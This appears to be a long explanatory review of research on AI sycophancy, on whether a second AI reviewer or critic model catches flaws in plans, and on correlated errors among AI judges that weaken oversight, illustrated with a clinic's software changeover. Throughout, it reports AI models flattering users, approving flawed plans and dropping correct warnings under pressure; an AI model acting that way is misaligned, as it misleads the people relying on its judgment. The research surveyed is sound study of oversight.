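A second approval is further evidence that a plan is sound only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the second reviewer is as agreeable as the first in the table, but its mistakes are independent. If both approve, the chance that the plan is sound rises from 54% to about 59%. If the second reviewer approves exactly the same flawed plans as the first, the chance stays at 54%. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same flaws, which is a serious problem for the third premise.

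Even if the reviewer finds new faults, this may not be because it is separate. The first assistant might have found them too if the manager had asked it to look. A fair test would give the same flawed plans to the original assistant with an instruction to find faults, to the same model in a new conversation, and to a different model, with equal time for each. The third premise holds only if the model in the new conversation or the different model finds real faults that the original assistant misses.

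The fourth premise depends on the user more than on the AI. People can dismiss a correct warning, as one participant did in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues. They can also accept a mistaken one and spoil a plan that was fine. An experiment that only counts the faults people notice would not detect this second harm. Researchers would have to assign the reviewer to some users at random and then compare the final plans, counting the flaws users fixed and the sound steps they broke.

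### Repairing the assistant instead

The rival proposal keeps a single assistant and makes it less sycophantic, which a developer can do by changing what training rewards. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving less weight to user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction, and rewarding disagreement when the facts warrant it. The paper does not test these changes, but they directly address the cause named in the first premise.

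Someone with access to a model's internals can also alter it after training. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite neutral answers in steps, first to be more and more sycophantic, then in the opposite direction. They looked for internal features whose activity rose steadily with the sycophancy, and suppressed or counteracted them as the model answered. This reduced sycophancy more than the instructions they tried for comparison. However, they tested only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and the clinic's manager could not do this to a commercial assistant.

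The manager can, however, write instructions for the assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits, point out problems in the user's reasoning, remain respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. On one benchmark, the instructions reduced the model's rate of agreement with users' stated views from 71.7% to 54.8%. On another, where the model's answers were repeatedly challenged, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 81.9%. The second result is especially relevant to an assistant that raises the import problem and then drops it when the manager says it'll be fine.

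The instructions did not clearly help people produce better work. In an experiment, 198 participants wrote complaint emails and revised them after feedback. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in quality between the final emails of people who used the instructed model and those of people who used the ordinary one. Participants also found the instructed model less respectful and less satisfying, which is a problem for any honest critic, whether or not it is a separate assistant. The emails were about the wrong pair of headphones, a subject that leaves little room for hidden flaws, so the instructions could have a larger effect on a complicated plan.

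How the instruction is worded matters a good deal. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how far six models followed a user's hints on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether video games make children smarter. Leaving out a small technical constant, their score for a yes-or-no question is:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user hints at yes / share of "yes" answers when the user hints at no)

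A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference, and a score of 1 means the model answers yes ten times as often when the user leans toward yes. On these debate questions, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, which means they answered yes between four and five times as often.

Adding "Do not be sycophantic" to the prompt reduced the effect in some models but increased it in Llama, and it did least when users sounded most certain. A longer prompt worked better. It used ten worked examples to get the model to identify the user's suggestion, consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and form its own view before answering. With this prompt, Llama's score fell to 0.07 or below for users who sounded fairly or completely certain. For the clinic, the equivalent would be to have the assistant consider what it would say if the manager had written "I think Sunday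 is too short".

The user's phrasing also has an effect. When Llama had to choose the better of two answers, a firm instruction to consider one of them certainly better produced a score of 1.83, while an equally confident question produced 0.02. Bhalla and Gligorić allowed only one-word answers, so their results are weak evidence of whether a model would point out a flaw in a page-long plan unprompted.

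### Objecting to sound plans

An assistant can also become too critical. In the experiments by Bhalla and Gligorić, Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users on the debate questions, and the longer prompt made this worse. When users sounded certain, its score was −0.374, meaning it said yes less than half as often when the user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no. An assistant that contradicts users this way is no more independent than one that agrees with them, because its answer still depends on the user's opinion. In a cruder case, a Llama 2 model that Cai and colleagues had made antagonistic told one of them that quitting smoking was a stupid idea.

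The overcritical assistant in the table approves only 30% of flawed plans, just like the discerning one, but it also rejects half of the sound ones. Its objection lowers the chance that a plan is sound only from 50% to 42%, so the manager would have good reason to stop listening to it.

Shapira and colleagues found a related trade-off between resisting a user's suggestions and accepting reliable ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so Opus 5 was also refusing corrections it should have accepted. Within a single model, the more that instructions against sycophancy reduced deference to the user, the more they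 reduced deference to reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.87 in the four commercial models.

The connection seems to lie partly inside the models. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues set to zero the 1,000 numerical weights, out of billions, that contributed most to deferring to users. The models became less sycophantic and kept their other abilities, but they also became less willing to correct a mistake when an expert or a textbook pointed it out. An assistant changed this way might rightly keep its answer when the manager gets annoyed, but also fail to correct that answer when the supplier confirms that the import runs at 4,000 records an hour.

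The longer prompt may avoid some of this. Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 real evidence for or against a claim and found that it still responded to the evidence while ignoring the user's tone. They ran this check on only one model. These results also may not apply to reviewing a plan. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that giving in on facts shares a mechanism with praising users' work too highly, so an assistant that no longer gives in on facts may still praise a plan too highly.

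### When a second voice is needless

If the repair works, the first premise of the argument for a second reviewer no longer holds, and so neither does the second. The manager would have an assistant like the discerning one in the table, whose approval is informative and whose objections are nearly always right. The manager could ask it for faults in one message. It would also have the earlier conversation, including, for instance, the manager's statement that the limit of 2,000 records an hour applies to each of four connections. A new reviewer without that detail might raise a false alarm.

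An assistant that has been corrected for flattery can still get a calculation wrong or leave out the reminders. A second reviewer might catch such errors, but that is a reason to double-check any assistant's work, including that of one that never flattered anyone. The argument holds only if the second reviewer tends to notice what the first one misses.

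## How independent a second AI reviewer is

The clinic's manager could get a reviewer that is likely to notice different faults by opening a new chat, switching to another company's model, or leaving their own opinion out of the request. Each change removes a different influence on the reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of independence between the model that writes something and the model that reviews it. The manager can also withhold information from the reviewer with any of these four kinds.

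| Kind of independence | In the clinic's case | Part of sycophancy it could remove | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the reviewer has not seen the conversation | The manager pastes the plan into a new chat | Agreement with opinions the manager gave earlier, and with the assistant's own earlier reasoning | Beliefs written into the plan |
| Temporal: the reviewer makes a single pass, without earlier reviews | The reviewer does not know that an earlier review approved the plan | Going along with the earlier verdict | Everything in the plan and the request |
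| Structural: the reviewer's role is not subordinate to the author | The reviewer does not work as the planning assistant's helper | Deference to whoever is in charge | A general habit of agreeing with users |
| Model: a different model reviews the plan | Google's Gemini reviews a plan made with ChatGPT | Habits peculiar to one model's training | Habits that all developers' training encourages |
| Withheld information | The reviewer does not learn who wrote the plan or what the manager hopes to hear | Deference to claims it never reads | Claims the plan cannot do without |

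Which of these matters most depends on what causes the agreement. Shapira and colleagues found that models give too much weight to a user's unsupported claims even when the user will not see the answer. If that is the main problem, switching models will help little while the plan still includes the claim that Sunday is long enough for the import. Deleting that claim might help more, but withholding facts, such as the contractor's four connections, can cause false alarms.

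Giving a reviewer a new role does not help if it reads the earlier verdict first. Song describes a pilot that chained three roles (worker, verifier and director). The later roles could see the earlier conclusions and only confirmed them.

### Starting a fresh conversation

Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports a test in which a model reviewed the same texts both in the conversation that produced them and in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, but no plans. In separate sessions, five errors were then planted in each text, each of a different type, such as a false fact or an internal contradiction. Claude reviewed the resulting texts three times under each of four conditions.

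Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall in one figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Reviews in a fresh session that contained only the text averaged 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for single reviews in the original conversation and 23.8% for fresh-session reviews that also included the original request. Second reviews in the original conversation scored 21.7%, the only result that was lower than the text-only score by a statistically significant margin. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that text-only fresh sessions outperformed all three alternatives, but two of those advantages depended on the first round of reviews, and Song withdrew those two claims.

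The fresh session also found much the same errors as the review in the original conversation. Song measured overlap as the number of errors that both reviews found, divided by the number that at least one found. The overlap between a fresh session and a review in the original conversation was 60%, compared with an average of 52% between two fresh sessions. There was therefore little sign that clearing the conversation changed which errors Claude noticed.

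This test was probably easy for Claude in the original conversation. The texts came from fixed requests, so no user had spent an hour arguing for a design. The planted errors came from other sessions, so Claude had not made them in the conversation where it reviewed the text. The manager's planning conversation would contain more of these influences, and a fresh session would start without them.

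Song's request for a second review thanked the model, said it might have missed something, and asked it to check again. Precision was 21%, compared with 26% for a single review. Such a request implies there are more faults to find, and an agreeable model can respond by listing weak ones. A manager who keeps asking "Anything else?" may get the same result.

### Whether models favour their own text

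Using the assistant's own model as the reviewer also risks self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above comparable output from others. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias tends to be stronger in models that are better at recognising their own output. It also cites work in which a model favoured the output of other models trained on text it had generated, so a reviewer with a different name is not always independent of the model it reviews.

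Some of this apparent favouritism may come from difficulty in judging. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is better, and so may choose its own wrong answer without favouring it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by taking questions that a judge had answered badly and comparing how readily it voted for its own answer with how readily it voted for an equally bad answer from another model. Only about half of the results from four earlier studies remained statistically significant under this check. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better answer, 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

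Telling a model who wrote something can change its verdict. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, which removed differences in writing style. The models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity and excluded two models whose ratings mostly fell on two neighbouring scores. With labels, all ten models rated selections labelled as their own higher than those labelled as another model's, by about 0.4 points on average, whether or not the label was true.

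The manager's simplest precaution is to paste in the plan without naming its author. Saying that another AI wrote it would probably lower the rating, but a harsher reviewer does not necessarily find more real faults. Chae and colleagues could not test whether it does, because story ingredients have no correct answer.

### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose two reviewers each have a recall of r, so each misses a share 1 − r of the real faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss (1 − r)² of the faults. Error correlation, written ρ, captures how far they miss the same faults more often than that. To calculate it, list every fault for each reviewer, with a 1 if the reviewer missed it and a 0 if not, and take the ordinary statistical correlation between the two lists. Each list has a variance of r(1 − r), so the correlation adds ρr(1 − r) to the overlap:

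share missed by both = (1 − r)² + ρr(1 − r)

For two reviewers with a recall of 40%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Missed by both | Caught by at least one | Added by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 64% | 24 points |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% | 12 points |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0 points |

Rearranging the formula shows that the pair catches r + (1 − ρ)r(1 − r) of the flaws, so the second reviewer's contribution falls linearly as the correlation ρ rises. At a correlation of 0.3, the second reviewer adds 70% of what an independent reviewer would add.

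The correlation can also be negative. If one reviewer looked only at timing and the other only at data, they might never find the same fault, and together they could catch 80% of the faults.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Two reviewers that find different faults will probably also raise different false alarms, and the manager has to read them all.

### Adding a different model

To test a second model, Song reused the 30 texts, their 150 planted errors and the 360 reviews by Claude, and added 540 reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for 900 sessions in all. In half of the new reviews, the model received the original request along with the text, and in the rest it received only the text.

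No outside model did significantly better than Claude in a fresh session when each worked alone. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at 32.3% with the request and 32.1% without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightest of the three, scored 24.0% and 27.0%, no better than Claude reviewing in its original conversation. Withholding the request raised the two Gemini models' scores by two or three points, but Song did not test whether these gains could be due to chance.

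Pairs of reviews gave a clearer result. One fresh-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both working from the text alone, together matched 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude matched 64 (42.7%), so the mixed pair gained 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). The mixed pair's advantage over two reviews by GPT-5.4 was smaller and not significant. On the 29 texts where every session had worked, the mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76.

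The mixed pair's lead over two Claude reviews may therefore come partly from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer. Claude's three rounds of fresh-session reviews matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, while the GPT-5.4 round in the main comparison matched 64. The headline figures are also the best results for each kind of pair. Across all rounds, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

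In the main comparison, Claude's recall was 37% and GPT-5.4's was 43%, close to the 40% in the table above. Independent reviewers with those recalls would together have caught 64% of the errors. In fact, both models caught 35 of the same errors and both missed 65, which implies a correlation of about 0.31 between the errors each caught. GPT-5.4 added 19 points to Claude's 37%, while an independent reviewer of the same ability would have added 27. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the combined recall by only 1.3 more points.

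Plans probably resemble Song's tutorials more than the programs. On tutorials, every outside model scored higher than Claude under any condition, while Claude in a fresh session did best on code. These comparisons have no confidence intervals, so they are only a hint that a second model could be more useful for a written plan than for a program. The planted errors most like a false assumption in a plan concerned whether something would work in its real environment, and they were among the hardest to find. Claude in a fresh session caught 13% of them, and GPT-5.4 with the request caught 26%.

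All the reviewers made many complaints that matched no planted error, and average precision never exceeded about 35%. Some of these complaints may have been correct, since the texts could have had other faults. But 187 of the outside models' 1,995 unmatched complaints seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in 136 of those the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer with older training data might wrongly tell the clinic that its new system has no import service.

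The experiment has serious weaknesses. One researcher did the work, and nobody checked by hand the program that matched complaints to errors. The program could credit a complaint for naming the right line even if it did not identify the error. All the texts were in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first round were in English, which may have lowered its score. Song excluded 14 failed sessions. Song also excluded one round of Claude's reviews in the original conversation, because 92% of that round's descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Claude's other reviews, which make up half of the main comparison, can't be verified because no raw output survives. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files on the computer, and Song has no record of which folder it was using. However, its complaints contain no sign that it saw the answers.

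Song also tried the comparison on published results from another benchmark, where models judged whether whole answers contained errors. When two reviews came from the same model, replacing one with a review from a different model changed recall by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. This does not support the main result, but it does not refute it either, because the models dated from early 2024 and the task was different.

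### Errors that models share

A much larger body of evidence comes from questions with fixed answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models, compared with 33% for random choice among three wrong options. Across another set of 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

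This matters for reviewing because a model is likely to accept another model's mistake if it would have made the same one. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it graded a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so a simple count of agreements makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure is:

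similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The observed agreement takes account of the probability each model gives each option, and two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. Nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on the multiple-choice version of the test.

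Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this pattern also holds for criticism, the manager could choose the two best models available and get two good reviewers that notice the same things.

Two studies of AI judges report correlations that can go straight into the two-reviewer formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. To convert this into a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula for k judges:

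effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that chose the better of two answers were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Errors had an average correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of one model that differed only in a random setting during training. A different model was therefore more independent than a near copy, but still far from fully independent. Two reviewers that each catch 40% of faults would together catch 58% if their errors had a correlation of 0.24, and 55% if it were 0.39. Song's pair, at 56.7%,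 falls between these figures.

Forecasts are closer to plans, since both concern what will happen. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure cannot go into the two-reviewer formula, because the way Spiro measured error produces some correlation even between unrelated forecasts. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast, so whenever an event happened, every model that had given it less than 100% was wrong in the same direction. The models are also old, and the answers may have been in some models' training data, though leaving out the questions where this was most likely did not lower the correlation.

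Spiro also found a hint that models share people's blind spots. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had been most biased on roughly the same topics as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five topics and could be chance. If the pattern is real, a second model may miss an assumption for the same reason the manager did.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best model alone. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the vote got 84.3% right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. This was partly because the vote gave weak models, the worst of which got 57.7% right, the same weight as strong ones. The models also tended to fail together, and those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

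### From fixed answers to open criticism

A multiple-choice test may overstate how much reviewers would share blind spots when they criticise a plan, because it offers only a few wrong answers and one is often tempting. Flaws in the tests also cause some shared errors. Several of the hardest Colombian questions were about a document the models hadn't been given, and one contained a misprint. In Kohli's test, the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so all nine models could be marked wrong on an ambiguous item even if their answers were reasonable.

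A vote also discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a plan's author can act on a lone objection. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. With so many models and only four options, some of those correct answers were probably lucky, and a person who does not know the law could not have told which answers were right. But if only one of 15 reviewers says the import takes 30 hours, the clinic's manager can check by dividing 60,000 by 2,000.

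But fixed answers could also understate the problem. A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, whereas the clinic's reviewer has to think of the possibility that the export file may not include reminders. Kohli cites research showing that models from different families write strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. If they have all learned the same idea of what changing software involves, they could all leave out the same step.

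Song did ask for open criticism, but the experiment would probably miss this kind of blind spot. According to Song's records, Claude planted the errors, so each was one that a current model could think of. Such a test is unlikely to include faults that no model would think of, which a second model would also miss. Researchers could look for these faults by giving models old plans that people had carried out and checking whether the models predicted what went wrong.

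## Critic models that search a plan for faults

In Song's tests, each reviewer read a text once and listed its faults. A critic of a plan usually has to check the revised version too, because a revision can introduce new faults.

### The procedure, run on the clinic's plan

The manager could open a new chat, paste in the plan and tell the model to work through six steps:

1. Read the plan and state its goal.
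2. List what the plan requires and what it assumes.
3. Go through the steps in order, checking whether each one can happen given what the earlier ones have left in place.
4. Report every fault with the reason it is a fault.
5. Return the plan for revision, either to the manager or to the assistant that helped write it.
6. Check the revised plan, and stop when there is nothing left to report or after a set number of rounds.

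For the clinic, the list in step 2 would include 60,000 records imported by midnight on Sunday, a complete export file, and receptionists who can use the new system when the clinic opens. In step 3, the critic tracks the clinic's situation through each day of the plan. The old system is gone after Friday, and after Saturday the clinic has a new one with no patient records in it. The new system holds at most 48,000 records by midnight on Sunday, and none of the receptionists know how to use it on Monday morning.

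| Fault | What the critic needs to find it |
|---|---|
| The import is too slow | Arithmetic on figures in the plan |
| Training comes after opening | The order of the steps, and the everyday knowledge that people need training before they use a system |
| There is no way back after Friday | Knowledge of the world: changes of software often go wrong |
| Nobody has checked for reminders | Knowledge that exports can leave data out, then an answer from the user |

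The critic may need to raise even the import fault as a question, since the limit of 2,000 an hour could apply to each connection. A question about the reminders does little harm if the file is complete, but if the critic asserts that they are missing, someone may spend Friday rebuilding it unnecessarily. A useful report therefore separates the faults the critic can demonstrate from its questions.

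Suppose the manager now starts the import at 6 pm on Saturday and moves the training to Saturday as well. Thirty hours later is exactly midnight on Sunday, so a single interruption would leave records behind. Staff also can't practise on the new system until it is installed, and the installation and training now have to fit into the same day. The revision introduced both problems, which is why a revised plan needs another check.

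In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025) had one model check 100 sequences of household actions that people had carried out in a simulated home. It flagged steps that were unnecessary, contradictory or missing, a second model applied the corrections, and the two repeated this up to five times. The four critic models found between 68% and 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked on a single pass, while a simple rule-based program found 22%. Between 85% and 100% of the errors the critics flagged were real.

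About 62% of the sequences needed no further changes after one round, and 96.5% had settled by the third. A settled sequence could still contain errors, because the loop ends when the critic flags nothing more, and a cautious critic leaves some errors unflagged. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever flagged a sound action, but about a third of the errors remained when it stopped flagging actions.

The people in this experiment, unlike those in most tests of plan checking, had produced the steps themselves. However, the sequences recorded what they did, and many of the errors were simple, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. The critics did worse when the problem was spread out over the sequence, for example when someone picked up an object long before using it. They also objected to some sound actions, including using the same plate twice. High precision on household chores therefore does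 not guarantee high precision on the clinic's assumptions.

### Critics as help for human reviewers

Early research on critic models aimed to help people judge AI-written text. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid evaluators to look for flaws in answers with and without seeing a model's criticisms. Evaluators who saw the model's criticisms wrote more criticisms in about the same time. They adopted roughly as many of the model's criticisms as unaided evaluators found on their own, and edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

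Most of the increase came from minor flaws, although evaluators also found more major and critical ones. The critiques helped evaluators more with omissions than with inaccuracies. This is mildly encouraging for plans, since planners can easily overlook a missing step. However, the answers in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) were mostly summaries, so evaluators could compare them with the original text. The clinic's manager has no such text to compare the plan with.

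Two years later, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred such models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. In ChatGPT's training data, the models found hundreds of errors in answers that human raters had called flawless, and most of those answers were not code. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than people without it 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

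The critics also invented bugs, which McAleese and colleagues warn can lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Teams of a contractor and a critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone but invented fewer, evidently because the contractors rejected some of the false complaints. Contractors who review code for a living are well placed to do that. The clinic's manager could dismiss a false complaint about arithmetic just as easily, but perhaps not one about how medical software stores reminders.

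### Can a model check its own plan?

While OpenAI was working on critic models to help people find faults, researchers in AI planning asked whether a model could find faults without a person's help. They mostly used puzzles such as Blocksworld, where a hand must rearrange stacked blocks one at a time. The rules are exact, so a conventional program can determine with certainty whether a plan works.

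Early results were discouraging. Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) found only a modest improvement when a model criticised its own plans, and the model approved many that were wrong. Stechly and colleagues (2024) compared self-critique with a perfect checker. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reproduces their figures: 40% of plans were correct with no critique, 55% with the model's own critique and 87% with the perfect checker. When misleading names disguised the same puzzle, the figures were 4%, 0% and 8%.

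Kambhampati, who worked on both studies, concluded that models should propose plans and something else should approve them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes his arrangement, LLM-Modulo, as relying on external checkers for correctness. The model can then make any number of mistakes, provided that the checker catches them and the model eventually proposes a plan that passes.

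The DeepMind paper (December 2025) reopened the question. In its procedure, a model writes a plan, criticises it and writes another, for up to ten rounds, with the failed plans and their critiques kept in its context. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, the share of correct Blocksworld plans rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when each plan was judged by a vote across five separate critiques. With a perfect checker in place of the critic, the share would have reached 91.5%. On delivery problems with trucks and planes, a single critique per round raised the share from 60.7% to 93.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each improved by roughly 21 points, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

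Much of the gain depended on how the researchers worded the request for a critique. They removed parts of it in turn, on a set of 1,000 harder puzzles where about 56% of first drafts were correct:

| What the critic's instructions contained | Correct plans at the end |
|---|---|
| The rules of the puzzle, and three numbered steps for checking each action | 79.5% |
| The numbered steps without the rules | 74.4% |
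| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to reason through the plan and verify it | 57.5% |

The critic in the last row had the instructions closest to what a user would naturally type, and it barely improved on the first draft. It used about three calls to the model per puzzle, compared with about six for the critic with full instructions, so having several attempts does not by itself explain the improvement. For the clinic, "Does this plan look all right?" is probably a poor request. A better one is to take each step, name what must be true before it can happen, check that it is true and write down what has changed afterwards.

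Checking a plan from its first step may also be efficient. In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025), Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal used a conventional program to find where model-written plans first broke a rule. Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke one at the first action.

The DeepMind critic still had the weakness that Valmeekam and colleagues had found. Its most frequent error by far was approving a wrong plan, and it rarely rejected a correct one. On the harder puzzles, it reached only 84.6%, even with voting. This kind of critic's objections therefore deserve more weight than its approval, much as with the agreeable assistant in the earlier table.

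External checkers have also improved. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models translate a written request into a formal description, which a conventional planning program then solved. This raised GPT-5.4's success rate on one set of delivery problems from 49.3% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash solved 96.8% of them unaided and improved very little with the method.

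Ordinary scheduling benefited much less. GPT-5.4's score rose from 82.9% to 85.3% at finding a time when several people could meet, but fell from 85.3% to 81.3% at planning a day of meetings in different places. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the models already had little room to improve on these tasks, and that the tasks need a different skill from planning long sequences of actions. Another model graded the answers, a method the researchers themselves consider fragile.

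A formal checker would also be limited to testing what the translation of the clinic's plan contains. If the model writes "import the file" and leaves out the reminders, the checker will approve a plan that loses them. The manager can still use external checks for parts of the plan, such as a spreadsheet for the import time, the contract for Friday's deadline and a phone call to the supplier about the connections.

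### Failures that show up later

In the puzzles, a plan stops when it breaks a rule, but a real plan can keep going. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied plans that continue after a fault. It had six models write action-by-action cooking plans for 100 tasks, then ran the plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 kinds of action and 262 objects. As in the puzzles, the models wrote the plans themselves, so the results measure how well a model checks its own work, not how well it checks a person's.

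Some failures were immediate, such as trying to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. Others were latent, meaning that every action succeeds and the damage appears later. A cook who slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board gets no warning, and washing the board afterwards will not make the salad safe. Missing reminders at the clinic would also be a latent failure, and staff might find out only when patients stopped turning up.

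At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors. Between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure, and between 20% and 45% contained an irreversible one. More of the plans would probably work for a human cook, because the simulated cook can hold only one object at a time. A plan fails if it has the cook pick up an egg while holding a bowl, whereas a person would put down the bowl without thinking. Latent failures are more relevant to plans that people carry out, because an error such as putting raw chicken on the salad board is just as dangerous for a person.

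Lu and colleagues then tried two ways of prompting the models to catch their own failures. In one, the model wrote a whole plan, reviewed it against a checklist and corrected it once. In the other, it predicted the consequences of each action before adding it to the plan. The table gives the percentage of plans with failures.

| Model | Failures counted | No check | Review afterwards | Prediction at each step |
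|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Any | 87% | 65% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | Latent | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Latent | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Any | 83% | 73% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Latent | 32% | 29% | 24% |

Lu and colleagues recommend prediction at each step, which cut latent failures per plan by up to 72%. The largest cut was for Claude Opus 4.6, and an ordinary critique afterwards reduced that model's latent failures by 75%. For the two strongest models, then, prediction did better than the critique mainly on immediate failures, and the two methods reduced latent failures about equally.

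The checklist named food safety, appliances and missing steps, and this content seems to have mattered. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, asking the model only to track the state of the kitchen left latent failures unchanged, at about 1.1 per plan, while asking it only to look for safety problems halved them. A critic apparently needs to know what sort of hidden harm to look for. The manager has no checklist for this software change, but could ask about data that might not arrive and steps that nobody can reverse. Another way to prompt for such problems is a premortem, in which the critic is told to assume that the plan has failed and explain why.

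Revision also increased the average number of failures per plan. After Gemini 3 Flash reviewed its plans, fewer of them had failures, but the average rose from 2.5 to 3.0. DeepSeek V3's average rose from 6.5 to 7.1. An assistant that automatically applies a critic's corrections is likely to break some steps that were fine.

### Plans that cannot work at all

The clinic's Sunday import has no solution as long as it must start and finish on Sunday. The critic's most valuable finding would be that no ordering of the steps will help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether models can recognise when a task is impossible. Their 50 tasks include moving blocks, assigning traffic to computer servers and placing hospital patients in suitable beds, and ten are impossible. In one of these, a server must handle more demand than it has capacity for.

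The models correctly identified the impossible tasks as impossible in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). In the other attempts, they nearly always produced a plan. They wrongly gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts, so a misunderstanding of "impossible" does not explain these failures.

In one of the arrangements, a critic reviewed every action before the acting model could take it. In 40 attempts at impossible tasks, the models with this critic never identified a task as impossible, while the same models without a critic did so five times. The critic also did little to prevent invalid actions on solvable tasks, which ended 66% of attempts with it and 67% without it. Its main effect was to increase the share of attempts that ran out of their allotted moves, from 0.6% to 15%.

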